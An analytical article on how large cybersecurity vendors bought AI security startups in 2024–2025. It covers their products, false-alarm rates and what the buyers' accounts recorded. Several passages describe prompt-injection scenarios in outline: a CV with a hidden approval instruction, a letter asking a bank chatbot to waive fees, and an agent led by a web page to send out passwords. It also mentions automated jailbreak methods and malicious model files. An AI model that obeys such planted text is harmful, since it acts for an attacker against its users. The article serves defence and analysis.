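# The AI security acquisitions of 2024 and 2025: Palo Alto Networks and its competitors

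## What AI security products do

Between August 2024 and November 2025, six large cybersecurity vendors, including Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, each bought a startup that makes AI security products. These products protect companies' AI models, applications and agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools and other software) from attack and misuse. Anand Oswal, a senior vice president at Palo Alto Networks, gave the reason for the purchases in *AI Security Pioneer Protect AI To Be Acquired by Palo Alto Networks* (2025), an announcement by Orrick, the law firm that advised Protect AI. He said AI applications "bring risks traditional security tools can't adequately handle", which is correct, although he had a commercial interest in saying so.

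AI security, which protects AI systems such as chatbots, is easy to confuse with "AI for security", which uses AI for ordinary security work such as spotting malware or sorting alerts. A vendor can advertise AI-powered security without selling anything that protects a chatbot. The buyers had sold AI for security for years before these acquisitions. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity*, the company's announcement that it was buying the startup Prompt Security, describes the purchase as a step "from AI for security to security for AI". Draft guidelines published in December 2025 by the US standards agency NIST also treat securing AI systems and AI-enabled cyber defence as separate areas of work.

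### Three dangers that older tools miss

A firewall allows or blocks network connections. Endpoint software, which developed from antivirus software, monitors the programs and files on a laptop or server. Both are designed to detect odd behaviour by computers, so they can miss a prompt injection, which consists of ordinary sentences.

Prompt injection is text that reaches a model through a user, a web page or a document and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows it. Databases had a similar weakness in the 1990s, and programmers fixed it by keeping commands strictly separate from data. Nobody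 can do that inside a language model, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks there is a good chance that the problem will never be completely fixed.

How much damage prompt injection does is harder to establish. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models, and practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running. It would not make the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says this is because companies already work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be true, but one would expect the same explanation if practitioners overrated the danger, and the incident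 record cannot settle which is the case.

A model file can carry hidden code. Companies download open models from hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face, and some file formats contain instructions that the computer runs to rebuild the model when the file is loaded. The best known of these formats is Pickle, a standard Python format. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that such formats let an attacker run arbitrary code. Safer formats exist, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Ian Swanson, Protect AI's chief executive, complained in Help Net Security's *Protect AI Guardian scans ML models* that companies check models less rigorously than "even a PDF file".

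Confidential data can leak into a chatbot without an attacker. In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting director of CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked him in a letter whether the report was accurate and what he had uploaded (Grassley, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the uploads set off internal security alerts and a departmental review. If so, the agency's monitoring detected the uploads but did not prevent them. An encrypted connection to a permitted website looks much the same to a firewall whether an employee is asking for a recipe or pasting in a contract.

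### Model scanning

Vendors sell four types of product to protect against these dangers, and most of the startups sold more than one. A bank that wants a customer-service chatbot, for example, could use all four.

The bank's developers start with an open model from Hugging Face. Before anyone loads it, a model scanner reads the file, unpacks any archives inside and looks for instructions that would run code, without executing them. It then gives the file a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and describes what it found. The scan takes place either on the public hub or when models enter the bank's own library of approved models. Hugging Face has shown findings from one such scanner, Protect AI's Guardian, on model pages since October 2024, and paying customers can also have Guardian block files automatically.

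Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. These issues are warnings, not confirmed attacks. Guardian treats any ability to run code as a risk, whatever the author intended, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. The post does not report how many of the 51,700 models were malicious. Hugging Face's labels in the sample that Qin and colleagues collected suggest that few popular models are. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, Hugging Face labeled 21 "unsafe", 2,998 "caution" and 5,840 "safe".

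Outside tests have found that scanners miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study by eBay researchers, ran three free scanners, including Protect AI's ModelScan, on synthetic test files. Of the 135 groups of files whose correct label was known, 70 were malicious and 65 were harmless. ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 groups. Those verdicts were all correct, but it left 48 of the malicious groups undecided. Its rival ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious groups but also raised warnings on 60 of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), which checked the scanners built into Hugging Face, found that Guardian raised warnings on some harmless models and that Hugging Face labeled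 files "Safe" in a format that none of its scanners supported.

So the bank needs someone who can read a warning and decide whether it matters. Even when a "safe" result is correct, it means only that the file is safe to load. The model inside may still follow a stranger's instructions or give customers bad advice.

### Red teaming

The developers now connect the model to the bank's account system and write its system prompt, the standing instructions that define its job. The bank then tests the finished chatbot with a red teaming tool, which sends it hostile prompts and checks the replies for failures, such as disclosing another customer's balance or promising a refund the chatbot has no authority to give.

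CalypsoAI, the startup that F5 bought, sold this as an automated service. CalypsoAI (2025) advertises tests that use more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month and produce a risk score. Protect AI's equivalent, Recon, came from its own earlier purchase of the startup SydeLabs. KMWorld's *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs* describes it as a library of known attacks combined with an AI agent, and says it covered six of OWASP's ten risks. The bank should run these tests before launch, and has to repeat them whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the tools the chatbot can reach.

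A risk score depends on which attacks went into it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI security startup Lakera, argues that many attacks in public test collections make defences look stronger than they are, because the attacks don't adapt to the defence and model providers already block them. Skilled people do adapt, but they are expensive, and automated attackers tend to lack variety. Ten thousand prompts a month measures only volume, and CalypsoAI's announcement doesn't give the share of real weaknesses that the prompts uncover, which the bank would want to know. Any weaknesses found must still be repaired.

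### Guardrails

Once the chatbot is live, a guardrail checks what goes into and comes out of the model, and blocks or edits anything that breaks a rule. Lakera, which Check Point bought, sold one called Lakera Guard. It takes in the user's message, any attached document and the model's reply, and its detectors score the text for signs of an attack or leaking data. According to Lakera's documentation, the product returns a yes-or-no flag and leaves the response to the customer's own application, which might refuse the request or pass it to a human.

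The bank also has to choose how strict the filter should be. Lakera offers four levels, from "lenient", which raises very few false alarms, to "paranoid", the default, which lets through very few attacks but flags more innocent messages. One customer might upload a letter with a hidden instruction to waive all fees, while another, whose card has just gone missing, might ask how thieves get past a PIN check. The filter should flag the letter but not the question, even though the question may contain more alarming words.

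No filter can anticipate every wording. David C tells buyers to beware of any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how they reduce it. SentinelOne had made that claim for Prompt Security that August. His main advice is to limit the damage with conventional software rules. For example, a chatbot that has no power to waive fees cannot waive them, however a customer words the request. OWASP recommends much the same. Neither recommendation requires a guardrail product, although a bank could sensibly use one alongside the rules.

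### What false alarms cost

Vendors often advertise the share of attacks they catch. When CrowdStrike bought Pangea, another guardrail maker, it said the technology would let customers block up to 99% of malicious prompts in under 30 milliseconds. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025) reports the claim without a false-alarm rate, so it is of little use to buyers.

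In an invented example, a bank's chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. The guardrail catches 95% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 950 attacks and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Fewer than 9% of the day's 10,940 alarms are real attacks. The table shows the results for other error rates with the same traffic.

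| Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% |

Raising the detection rate, which is the figure vendors advertise, barely changes the last column. Reducing false alarms on ordinary traffic changes it much more, because nearly all traffic is ordinary. Overall accuracy is also unhelpful, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with about 99% for this guardrail.

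False alarms cost the bank money. If the chatbot refuses every flagged prompt, it turns away almost 10,000 honest requests a day, and those customers phone the bank instead. If staff review the alarms at a minute each, the work fills about 23 eight-hour shifts. To avoid these costs, a bank is likely to turn the sensitivity down or switch the guardrail off, and then the 95% detection rate no longer applies. A vendor that can hold false alarms to one in a thousand has a product that a large bank can leave running, which is worth more commercially than another four percentage points of detection.

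Lakera's paper is the most detailed study of this trade-off by any of the acquired startups. Pfister and colleagues score a defence as $V = (1-\lambda)Q + \lambda R$, where $Q$ measures security (for instance, the share of attackers who fail) and $R$ measures usefulness (for instance, the share of honest sessions that finish without a block). A defence that blocks everything has perfect security and no usefulness. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

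The researchers collected data on attackers through Gandalf, Lakera's public game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. In October and November 2024 they randomly varied the defence, the task and the underlying OpenAI model, and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. They tested the defences' usefulness separately, on 1,000 everyday prompts and 60 legitimate prompts they had written to look suspicious. The results often depended heavily on which set they used, so a bank should measure false alarms on its own customers' messages.

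Three simple defences (a word filter, a second model acting as checker and a strict system prompt) caught different attacks. All three blocked the same attack only 14.5% of the time, which is a reason to layer them. The strict system prompt had a drawback, because it shortened and changed the model's answers even when it blocked nothing. Cutting off a session after three flags stopped 75% of the attacks that had passed every single-message check, but it also shut out some honest users. Players solved fewer levels when the model had a narrow job, which suggests that a chatbot limited to discussing bank accounts would be easier to defend.

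The experiment has limits, several of them listed in the paper. Guarding a password is a narrow task, and the OpenAI models involved are now old. The researchers built the defences for the game, so the results don't measure how well Lakera Guard works.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) independently tested fifteen downloadable prompt-injection detectors on the kind of text that AI agents read. False alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%, and a detector's success on one set of attacks was a poor guide to its success on another. To measure false alarms, Liu replayed the correct steps of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with no attacker present, so every flag was a mistake. Protect AI's open detector from 2024 flagged 30% of these harmless messages. Because an agent reads several messages per task and one flag can halt it, the detector would have stopped 69%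 of the tasks. It had flagged only about 1% of ordinary emails. In one banking task, another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest danger score to a message confirming that the user's password had been updated. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms, so frequent false alarms are not inherent to such detectors. Liu had no access to closed commercial products, so the paper does not show how Lakera Guard or Pangea would have performed.

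### AI usage monitoring

The bank's staff also use chatbots. A complaints handler who wants a summary of a customer's long conversation with the bank's chatbot might paste the transcript, including the customer's name and account number, into a public AI service. None of the controls around the bank's own model would detect this.

AI usage monitoring records and controls which AI tools employees use and what data they send to them. Prompt Security, which SentinelOne bought, uses a browser extension and a small program on the employee's device to identify the AI service and inspect each prompt before it is sent. According to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025), administrators can decide which teams may use which services, and can either block a service or allow it and filter out sensitive business data. In the complaints handler's case, the software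 could replace the account number with a placeholder and let the rest of the transcript through. The security team gets a searchable log of every prompt and response. Pangea sold a similar product that combined a browser extension with an AI gateway, a checkpoint that AI traffic passes through.

The control covers only what happens within the software, so it cannot stop a handler from photographing the screen with a private phone. Confidential material is also hard to recognise. A filter can match an account number by its fixed format, but a paragraph about an unannounced merger reads like any other business prose, and a filter strict enough to catch it will also interrupt a lot of harmless work. SentinelOne calls the product's visibility "unparalleled" but gives no error rate. Logging every prompt creates another risk, because the log gathers in one place the material that the bank did not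 want to leak.

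## Who bought whom between August 2024 and November 2025

All six startups sold some form of guardrail. The table lists the purchases in order of announcement. Where the last date is a target, the companies gave it when they announced the deal.

| Buyer | Startup | What the startup sold | Destination platform | Announced | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Red teaming, guardrails | Security Cloud, as AI Defense | August 26, 2024 | September 24, 2024 |
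| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model scanning, red teaming, guardrails | Prisma AIRS | April 28, 2025 | July 22, 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | AI usage monitoring, guardrails | Singularity | August 2025 | Target: end of October 2025 |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | Red teaming, guardrails | Application Delivery and Security Platform | September 11, 2025 | Target: September 30, 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails, red teaming | Infinity | September 16, 2025 | Target: fourth quarter of 2025 |
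| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Guardrails, AI usage monitoring | Falcon | September 16, 2025 | By December 2, 2025 |

### Cisco and Robust Intelligence

Cisco, the networking equipment maker, was the first to buy, eight months before Palo Alto Networks. It bought Robust Intelligence, a startup its investment arm had backed a couple of years earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Cisco announced the purchase on August 26, 2024, and added a note to the announcement on September 24 saying that the deal was complete. A later Cisco web page dates the purchase to October, but the note was written at the time and is better evidence.

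Robust Intelligence sold what it called algorithmic red teaming, in which software writes the hostile prompts. It also sold a guardrail called AI Firewall, which Cisco describes as the industry's first. The startup publicised Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method that uses AI to bypass the safety rules of models such as GPT-4 within minutes.

Cisco contributed its position in customers' networks. Cisco (2024) planned to insert the startup's checks into "existing data flows" by building them into the security and networking products that customers already ran, so they would not have to send their AI traffic through another checkpoint.

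On January 15, less than four months after the deal closed, Cisco (2025) unveiled the resulting product, AI Defense. One half is for companies that build AI applications. It finds those applications across public and private clouds, tests the models for hundreds of possible failures, and recommends guardrails for the weaknesses it finds. This is a sensible way to combine the two things Robust Intelligence sold, since otherwise somebody has to make the repairs listed in a red-teaming report by hand. The other half monitors AI usage. heise online's *AI Defense* traces the product to both Robust Intelligence and Armorblox, another startup that Cisco had bought.

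Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, explained how AI Defense would work with Cisco's existing products in SiliconANGLE's *Unpacking Cisco AI Defense* (2025). Multicloud Defense supplies data on which applications are running in public clouds. Hypershield can enforce a decision on the switch that connects a rack of servers, or on a server itself through a small program inside the operating system. Alerts go to Splunk, Cisco's log-analysis business. Patel said AI Defense, Hypershield, Multicloud Defense and Secure Access are worth far more together than separately.

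That sum does not account for encryption. A switch cannot tell encrypted prompts apart, so another component has to read and judge the text before the switch can act on it. Zeus Kerravala, the analyst who wrote the article, liked the plan but thought only the product itself, which Cisco promised for March 2025, would prove that it worked.

### Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI

Palo Alto Networks, which started in firewalls, already had its own guardrail product. Jaimin Patel (2024) announced it in October 2024 in *Secure AI Applications by Design. AI Runtime Security, Now Available*. It was for applications running on Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. It mapped a company's AI applications, models and datasets, blocked prompt injections, and checked what the applications sent out against more than 1,000 patterns of sensitive data. Patel doesn't mention a tool for scanning a model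 file before loading it or for attacking a finished chatbot to test it.

Protect AI's platform included Guardian, Recon and a guardrail called Layer. The company was founded in 2022, and GeekWire lists four companies or projects it had acquired (Laiyer AI, SydeLabs, Rebuff and Huntr). GeekWire puts its staff at around 120, in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Huntr is a community of security researchers who look for flaws in AI software, and it had more than 17,000 members by the time Protect AI was sold.

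On April 28, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy Protect AI. The same day, it launched Prisma AIRS, the platform that Protect AI would join, and listed five functions for it. The last column below is an inference from what each company sold before the deal and what Palo Alto Networks published afterwards.

| Function at launch | What it does | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
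| Model scanning | Looks for tampering and malicious code in models | Protect AI (Guardian) |
| Red teaming | Attacks an AI application automatically and adapts to its replies | Protect AI (Recon) |
| Runtime security | Blocks prompt injection, data leaks and toxic content | Palo Alto Networks (AI Runtime Security), with some overlap from Protect AI's Layer |
| Posture management | Finds excessive permissions, exposed data and wrong settings | Unclear |
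| Agent security | Guards agents against impersonation, altered memory and misuse of tools | Unclear |

The first two rows are less certain than they look. In its April launch announcement, Palo Alto Networks advertised all five functions, almost three months before it owned Protect AI, and said only that the purchase would enhance the platform. Read literally, the announcement means the company already had its own model scanner and red teaming agent.

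Later documents suggest otherwise. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) gives October 2025 as the release date for automated red teaming in Prisma AIRS, so customers probably could not use that function, at least in its present form, when the platform launched. Recon had a library of 450 simulated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Palo Alto Networks advertised more than 500 for the October version of Prisma AIRS. The link to Protect AI is closer for model scanning. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says this function uses findings from Huntr, and the scanning figures in the post link to Protect AI's pages. The scanner also uses WildFire, Palo Alto Networks' older malware service, so it is not just a renamed Guardian.

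The deal closed on July 22, 2025, ahead of the company's October 31 deadline. In its completion notice, Palo Alto Networks credited the same five functions to the two companies jointly, without saying which company supplied each one. Integration took longer, and the two companies still had separate booths at the Black Hat security conference two weeks later. On October 28, six months after announcing the deal, Palo Alto Networks released Prisma AIRS 2.0 and declared the "native integration" of Protect AI complete.

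Version 2.0 has three main modules, for agents, red teaming and models. The agent module looks for every AI agent in a company, including those the security team doesn't know about, maps what each has permission to do, and inspects its calls to other software while it runs. The model module searches for hidden code, and Palo Alto Networks says it can also detect poisoned training data and "architectural backdoors", which are hidden behaviours built into the model's structure. Those are much harder to find than a malicious instruction in a Pickle file, and the company gave no detection rate for them.

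Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became vice president of product for Prisma AIRS. His appointment is some further evidence that the platform drew heavily on Protect AI. He was still at Palo Alto Networks in 2026, when a speaker's biography for a company event, *Ian Swanson*, listed him as vice president of product for AI security. Swanson had founded Protect AI with Badar Ahmed, its chief technology officer, and Daryan Dehghanpisheh, its president. GeekWire reported after the sale that two of the co-founders had announced new roles at Palo Alto Networks.

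### SentinelOne, F5 and Check Point

The next four deals came within about six weeks. In August 2025 SentinelOne, which sells endpoint software, announced that it would buy Prompt Security, a startup founded in 2023, and expected to close the deal by the end of October, according to CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025). SentinelOne planned to add the technology to its Singularity platform. This was a short step into AI security for SentinelOne, because its software already ran on customers' laptops. Prompt Security's software ran there too, but it read what employees typed into chatbots.

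F5 came to AI security from application delivery. Its products sit in front of a company's applications, distribute incoming requests among servers and block attacks. On September 11, 2025, it announced the purchase of CalypsoAI, whose red teaming and guardrails would go into the F5 Application Delivery and Security Platform. A bank that uses F5 could then check customers' messages to its chatbot at a point they already pass through. CalypsoAI was founded in 2018, and both companies stressed that its controls work with any model on any cloud. A bank could therefore keep the same guardrails when it changes models, which it could not do with guardrails built into one provider's model.

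On September 16, 2025, Check Point announced that it would acquire Lakera, and CrowdStrike also announced an acquisition. SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera* confirms that the two announcements came on the same day. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* says Check Point made its announcement on a Monday, but September 16 was a Tuesday.

Check Point, best known for firewalls, already sold GenAI Protect, an AI usage monitoring product. Acquiring Lakera gave it stronger protection for the AI applications its customers build, through Lakera Guard and through Lakera Red, a red teaming tool that ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. Check Point planned to use the technology across its Infinity platform and to make Lakera the foundation of a new research centre for AI security. Lakera's engineers worked in Zurich and San Francisco.

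CyberScoop also reports Lakera's claims that its product detects more than 98% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 0.5%, and responds in under 50 milliseconds. CrowdStrike's 99% figure for Pangea came without a false-alarm rate. With the invented bank's traffic, rates of 98% and 0.5% would produce 980 real alarms and 4,995 false ones a day, so about one alarm in six would be real.

### CrowdStrike's AI detection and response

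CrowdStrike built its business on endpoint detection and response, and it bought Pangea to offer the same kind of service for AI. George Kurtz, its chief executive, called the new service "AI detection and response". In endpoint detection and response, a sensor on each laptop or server records what programs do, such as opening files, starting other programs and contacting outside addresses. Software searches these records for signs of an attack, and the security team can then cut the machine off from the network.

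The new product applies that method to a different set of records. In a blog post that SiliconANGLE quoted, CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, wrote that CrowdStrike "protects the foundation" (endpoints, cloud workloads, data, identities and AI models), while Pangea "secures the interactions: prompts, responses, and agent communications". Kurtz listed places where Pangea could collect these interactions, including the browser, the application, the gateway and the software development pipeline.

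Suppose a programmer's AI agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, then copies a file of passwords to a stranger's server. The endpoint sensor can record the agent opening the file and making the connection, but the programmer has permitted both actions, and the record doesn't show why the agent took them. Pangea's software can capture the text that went into the model and the command that came out. With both records in Falcon, an analyst could trace the theft back to the web page, cut off the laptop and look for other agents that had read the same page, which neither record alone would allow.

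The benefit depends on how well CrowdStrike joins the two, which it was still only planning to do in September 2025. The name also suggests that Pangea's technology could be used as more than a plain guardrail. A detection product can send a doubtful prompt to an analyst and let the conversation continue instead of blocking it. Pangea can also block prompts, so customers would have to decide which ones to block and which to send to an analyst.

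In its quarterly results, published on December 2, CrowdStrike (2025) listed Pangea as acquired. An addition to its Falcon platform could be easy to sell, because CrowdStrike sells Falcon in modules and, according to the same results, 49% of its subscription customers had adopted six or more by October 31, 2025.

CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, which compete for the same endpoint customers, also made similar purchases outside AI security. In the same season, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Onum and SentinelOne agreed to buy Observo AI. Onum and Observo AI both manage the flow of security data into a central system.

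### Four other deals

Tenable, which finds weaknesses in companies' systems, announced in May 2025 that it would buy Apex Security, a startup that monitors and controls AI use, for its Tenable One platform. Snyk, which checks software code for flaws, bought Invariant Labs in June 2025 for its work on protecting AI agents. Cato Networks, which sells networking and security as one cloud service, bought Aim Security in September 2025 for its usage monitoring and its protection for private AI applications, and planned to add both to its platform by early 2026. Zscaler, which routes companies' internet traffic through its own cloud to inspect it, bought the red-teaming startup SPLX in November 2025.

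### Similar startups, different products

Most buyers added AI security to the part of a customer's systems where they already operated. Cisco added it to the network, SentinelOne and CrowdStrike to the endpoint, and F5 to application traffic. Robust Intelligence, CalypsoAI and Pangea had all sold guardrails. After the acquisitions, Cisco offered Robust Intelligence's guardrails as part of the network, F5 offered CalypsoAI's as a filter in front of applications, and CrowdStrike offered Pangea's as a source of evidence for security teams.

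A product's location determines what it can monitor. Sensors on a bank's laptops cannot detect the prompts that customers type into its chatbot on their own phones. A filter in front of the chatbot can detect those prompts, but not a complaints handler pasting a transcript into a public AI service. A bank worried about both would need controls in two places, and might well buy them from two vendors whose announcements promise much the same protection.

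The pattern has exceptions. Pangea's gateway gave CrowdStrike a checkpoint away from the endpoint, and Cisco's red teaming happens before an application has any traffic to inspect. Palo Alto Networks fits the pattern least well. Its clearest gains from Protect AI were model scanning and red teaming, which are part of developing an AI system and have little to do with where a firewall sits. The tie to its older business is commercial. Customers pay for Prisma AIRS with the same prepaid credits they use for Palo Alto Networks' software firewalls, so a company with leftover credits can try it without a new purchase.

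## What the buyers paid and what they recorded they had bought

Reported prices for the six startups run from $180 million for CalypsoAI to $650 million for Protect AI. Forrester, a technology research firm, lists them in *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* and says eight vendors, including Cato Networks and Tenable, spent more than $2.0 billion in 18 months. The buyers' accounts later had to show what they paid, and all five recorded prices are lower than the reported ones.

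| Startup | Buyer | Reported price | Price recorded by the buyer | Developed technology | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | $634.5 million | $70.0 million (11%) | $515.8 million (81%) |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | $222.7 million, net of cash acquired | $13.2 million (6%) | $210.2 million (94%) |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | $145.2 million | $16.9 million (12%) | $114.2 million (79%) |
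| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million | $160.2 million | $20.0 million (12%) | $131.3 million (82%) |
| Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | About $190 million, net cash | – | – |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million (estimate) | No separate figure | – | – |

The percentages are shares of the recorded price. All four splits are preliminary.

Forrester estimates that Cisco paid $500 million for Robust Intelligence, which looks too high. Cisco (2025) reports that all its acquisitions in the year to July 26, 2025, including Robust Intelligence, added $191 million of goodwill, less any businesses it sold. Goodwill made up at least 79% of the price in the four deals with a published split, and at that rate a $500 million purchase would have added about $395 million alone. Cisco probably paid much less than $500 million, perhaps $240 million or under, though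 it may instead have sold a large business or put an unusually high value on the startup's software.

Forrester's total is based on these reported prices, which add up to between $2.5 billion and $2.6 billion. Replacing five of them with the recorded figures and reducing the Robust Intelligence price to $240 million lowers the sum to roughly $2.0 billion. Forrester's total is therefore still about right, even though most of the prices behind it are too high.

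### How the accounts divide a price

Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to US regulators, lists purchase consideration of $634.5 million for Protect AI. Purchase consideration is the amount a buyer records as the price, and here it consisted of $607.4 million in cash and $27.1 million in share awards.

Palo Alto Networks then valued the assets and liabilities it could identify separately. Protect AI had $50.5 million in cash and $70.0 million of existing software, which the accounts call developed technology. Its remaining liabilities exceeded its remaining assets by $1.8 million, which brings the net total to $118.7 million. Palo Alto Networks recorded the other $515.8 million of the price as goodwill.

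Goodwill is therefore a remainder that nobody values directly. Palo Alto Networks attributes it mainly to Protect AI's workforce and to the benefits it expects from building the startup's technology into its own platforms, but doesn't say how much of the $515.8 million it attributes to each. Accounting rules don't let a buyer list employees as a separate asset, because a company doesn't own them.

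The value of the software is also an estimate. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology by the "relief-from-royalty" method, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report. The buyer estimates what it would have had to pay to license the software from another company, then calculates what those future payments are worth today. Suppose a startup's existing software should bring in $20 million a year for six years, and a licence would cost 15% of sales. Owning the software saves the buyer $3 million a year. At a discount rate of 12%, and ignoring tax, six years of savings are worth about $12.3 million today.

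Those inputs are invented, since CrowdStrike doesn't publish its own, but they give a value close to the $13.2 million it recorded for Pangea. A young company's software gets a low value because the method depends on expected sales. Excellent software with few customers can therefore be worth less in the accounts than mediocre software with many. Extra sales that come from combining the two companies count towards goodwill.

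### Share awards and the gap between the prices

Palo Alto Networks also issued $106.5 million of share awards to replace those that people at Protect AI already held. Only $27.1 million of this counts toward the purchase price, because it relates to work done before the deal closed. The company will record the other $79.4 million as pay over the following years, as the staff earn it. Adding that to the purchase consideration of $634.5 million gives a total cost of $713.9 million. The reported figure of $650 million matches neither total, and Palo Alto Networks doesn't reconcile them.

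For Pangea the gap is $37.3 million. CrowdStrike subtracts Pangea's $9.4 million of cash, which explains a quarter of the gap. CrowdStrike also leaves out share awards for future work and doesn't give their value. Those awards could account for the remaining $27.9 million, but this is a guess.

SentinelOne's figures allow a rougher check. It gave 1,555,099 shares for Prompt Security but counted only $17.2 million of their value toward the purchase price, or about $11 a share. The restricted shares it granted that year were worth $19.10 each on average. Some of the sellers probably received shares that they forfeit if they leave, which count as later pay. SentinelOne also took over 415,109 share options and counted less than $1 million of their value toward the price. Valuing every share and option at $19.10 brings the whole package to about $179 million, which leaves about $70 million of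 the reported $250 million unexplained.

F5 recorded paying $145.2 million in cash for CalypsoAI and doesn't explain the $34.8 million difference from the reported price. Check Point's *6K Q4 FY25*, a filing that foreign companies make to US regulators, gives about $190 million for Lakera as "net cash consideration". That wording would normally exclude the startup's own cash and any payment in shares, so the total price may have been higher. It would have to include about $110 million more to reach $300 million.

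A reported price can include pay that staff have yet to earn, or it can be a bad estimate. The recorded prices are better evidence of what the sellers received for their companies, but they understate what the buyers committed to spend.

### Did the buyers pay for people or for software?

Technology made up 6% to 12% of the price. Goodwill is usually high for any young software company, so this low share alone doesn't show that the buyers wanted the engineers and cared little for the product. The fair comparison is with other startups that the same vendors bought. The table gives developed technology as a share of the recorded price.

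| Buyer | AI security startup | Other startups |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI 11% | Cider 14%, Dig 18%, Talon 29% |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea 6% | Onum 8%, Adaptive Shield 11%, Flow Security 14% |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security 12% | PingSafe 10%, Observo AI 16% |

For Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the AI security startup has the lowest share of the four deals in its row. For SentinelOne, it is in the middle. (CrowdStrike's percentages exclude the startups' cash and the others include it, but using the same basis for all of them doesn't change the order within any row.) The sample is very small, with three AI security deals and eight others. If the order within each row were random, the AI startup would come last for both Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike one time in sixteen. There may be a real difference, but it is modest, and Adaptive Shield, whose business is unrelated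 to protecting AI models, has almost exactly the same share as Protect AI.

Share awards are a more direct test of whether a buyer mainly wanted the staff, since such a buyer has to pay them to stay. Protect AI had around 120 employees, and the $79.4 million of later pay from replacement awards averages about $660,000 each, though founders and senior engineers may hold most of it. That pay was equal to 13% of the price of Protect AI, a lower percentage than in Palo Alto Networks' purchases of Talon (20%), Cider (24%) and Dig (25%). The company may also have granted new awards, so the comparison is incomplete, but it does not support the idea that staff were an unusually large part of the reason for buying Protect AI.

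The accounts are clearer about customers, and they show that the buyers of these AI security companies were not paying for established businesses. Palo Alto Networks recorded no customer relationships for Protect AI, and neither did CrowdStrike for Pangea or F5 for CalypsoAI. SentinelOne recorded $1.6 million of them for Prompt Security. By contrast, when Palo Alto Networks bought part of IBM's QRadar business in 2024, it recorded $464.0 million of customer relationships, 41% of the price, and only $12.0 million of technology.

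The buyers also disagreed about how long the software would last. CrowdStrike gave Pangea's technology a useful life of six years. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's five, the same as for its three earlier startup acquisitions, and F5 gave CalypsoAI's a little over four. SentinelOne gave Prompt Security's technology only two years, although it gave five to that of Observo AI, which it bought in the same month. SentinelOne may have planned to rewrite Prompt Security's product quickly, or expected attacks and AI tools to change so fast that the software would soon be outdated. In either case, SentinelOne would value engineers who could build the next version more than the existing software.

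The buyers plausibly valued the startups' employees more than their software, especially at Prompt Security. The goodwill figures are not enough to show this, because goodwill also reflects the sales that the buyer hopes to make with the startup's product.

### Why the vendors bought instead of building

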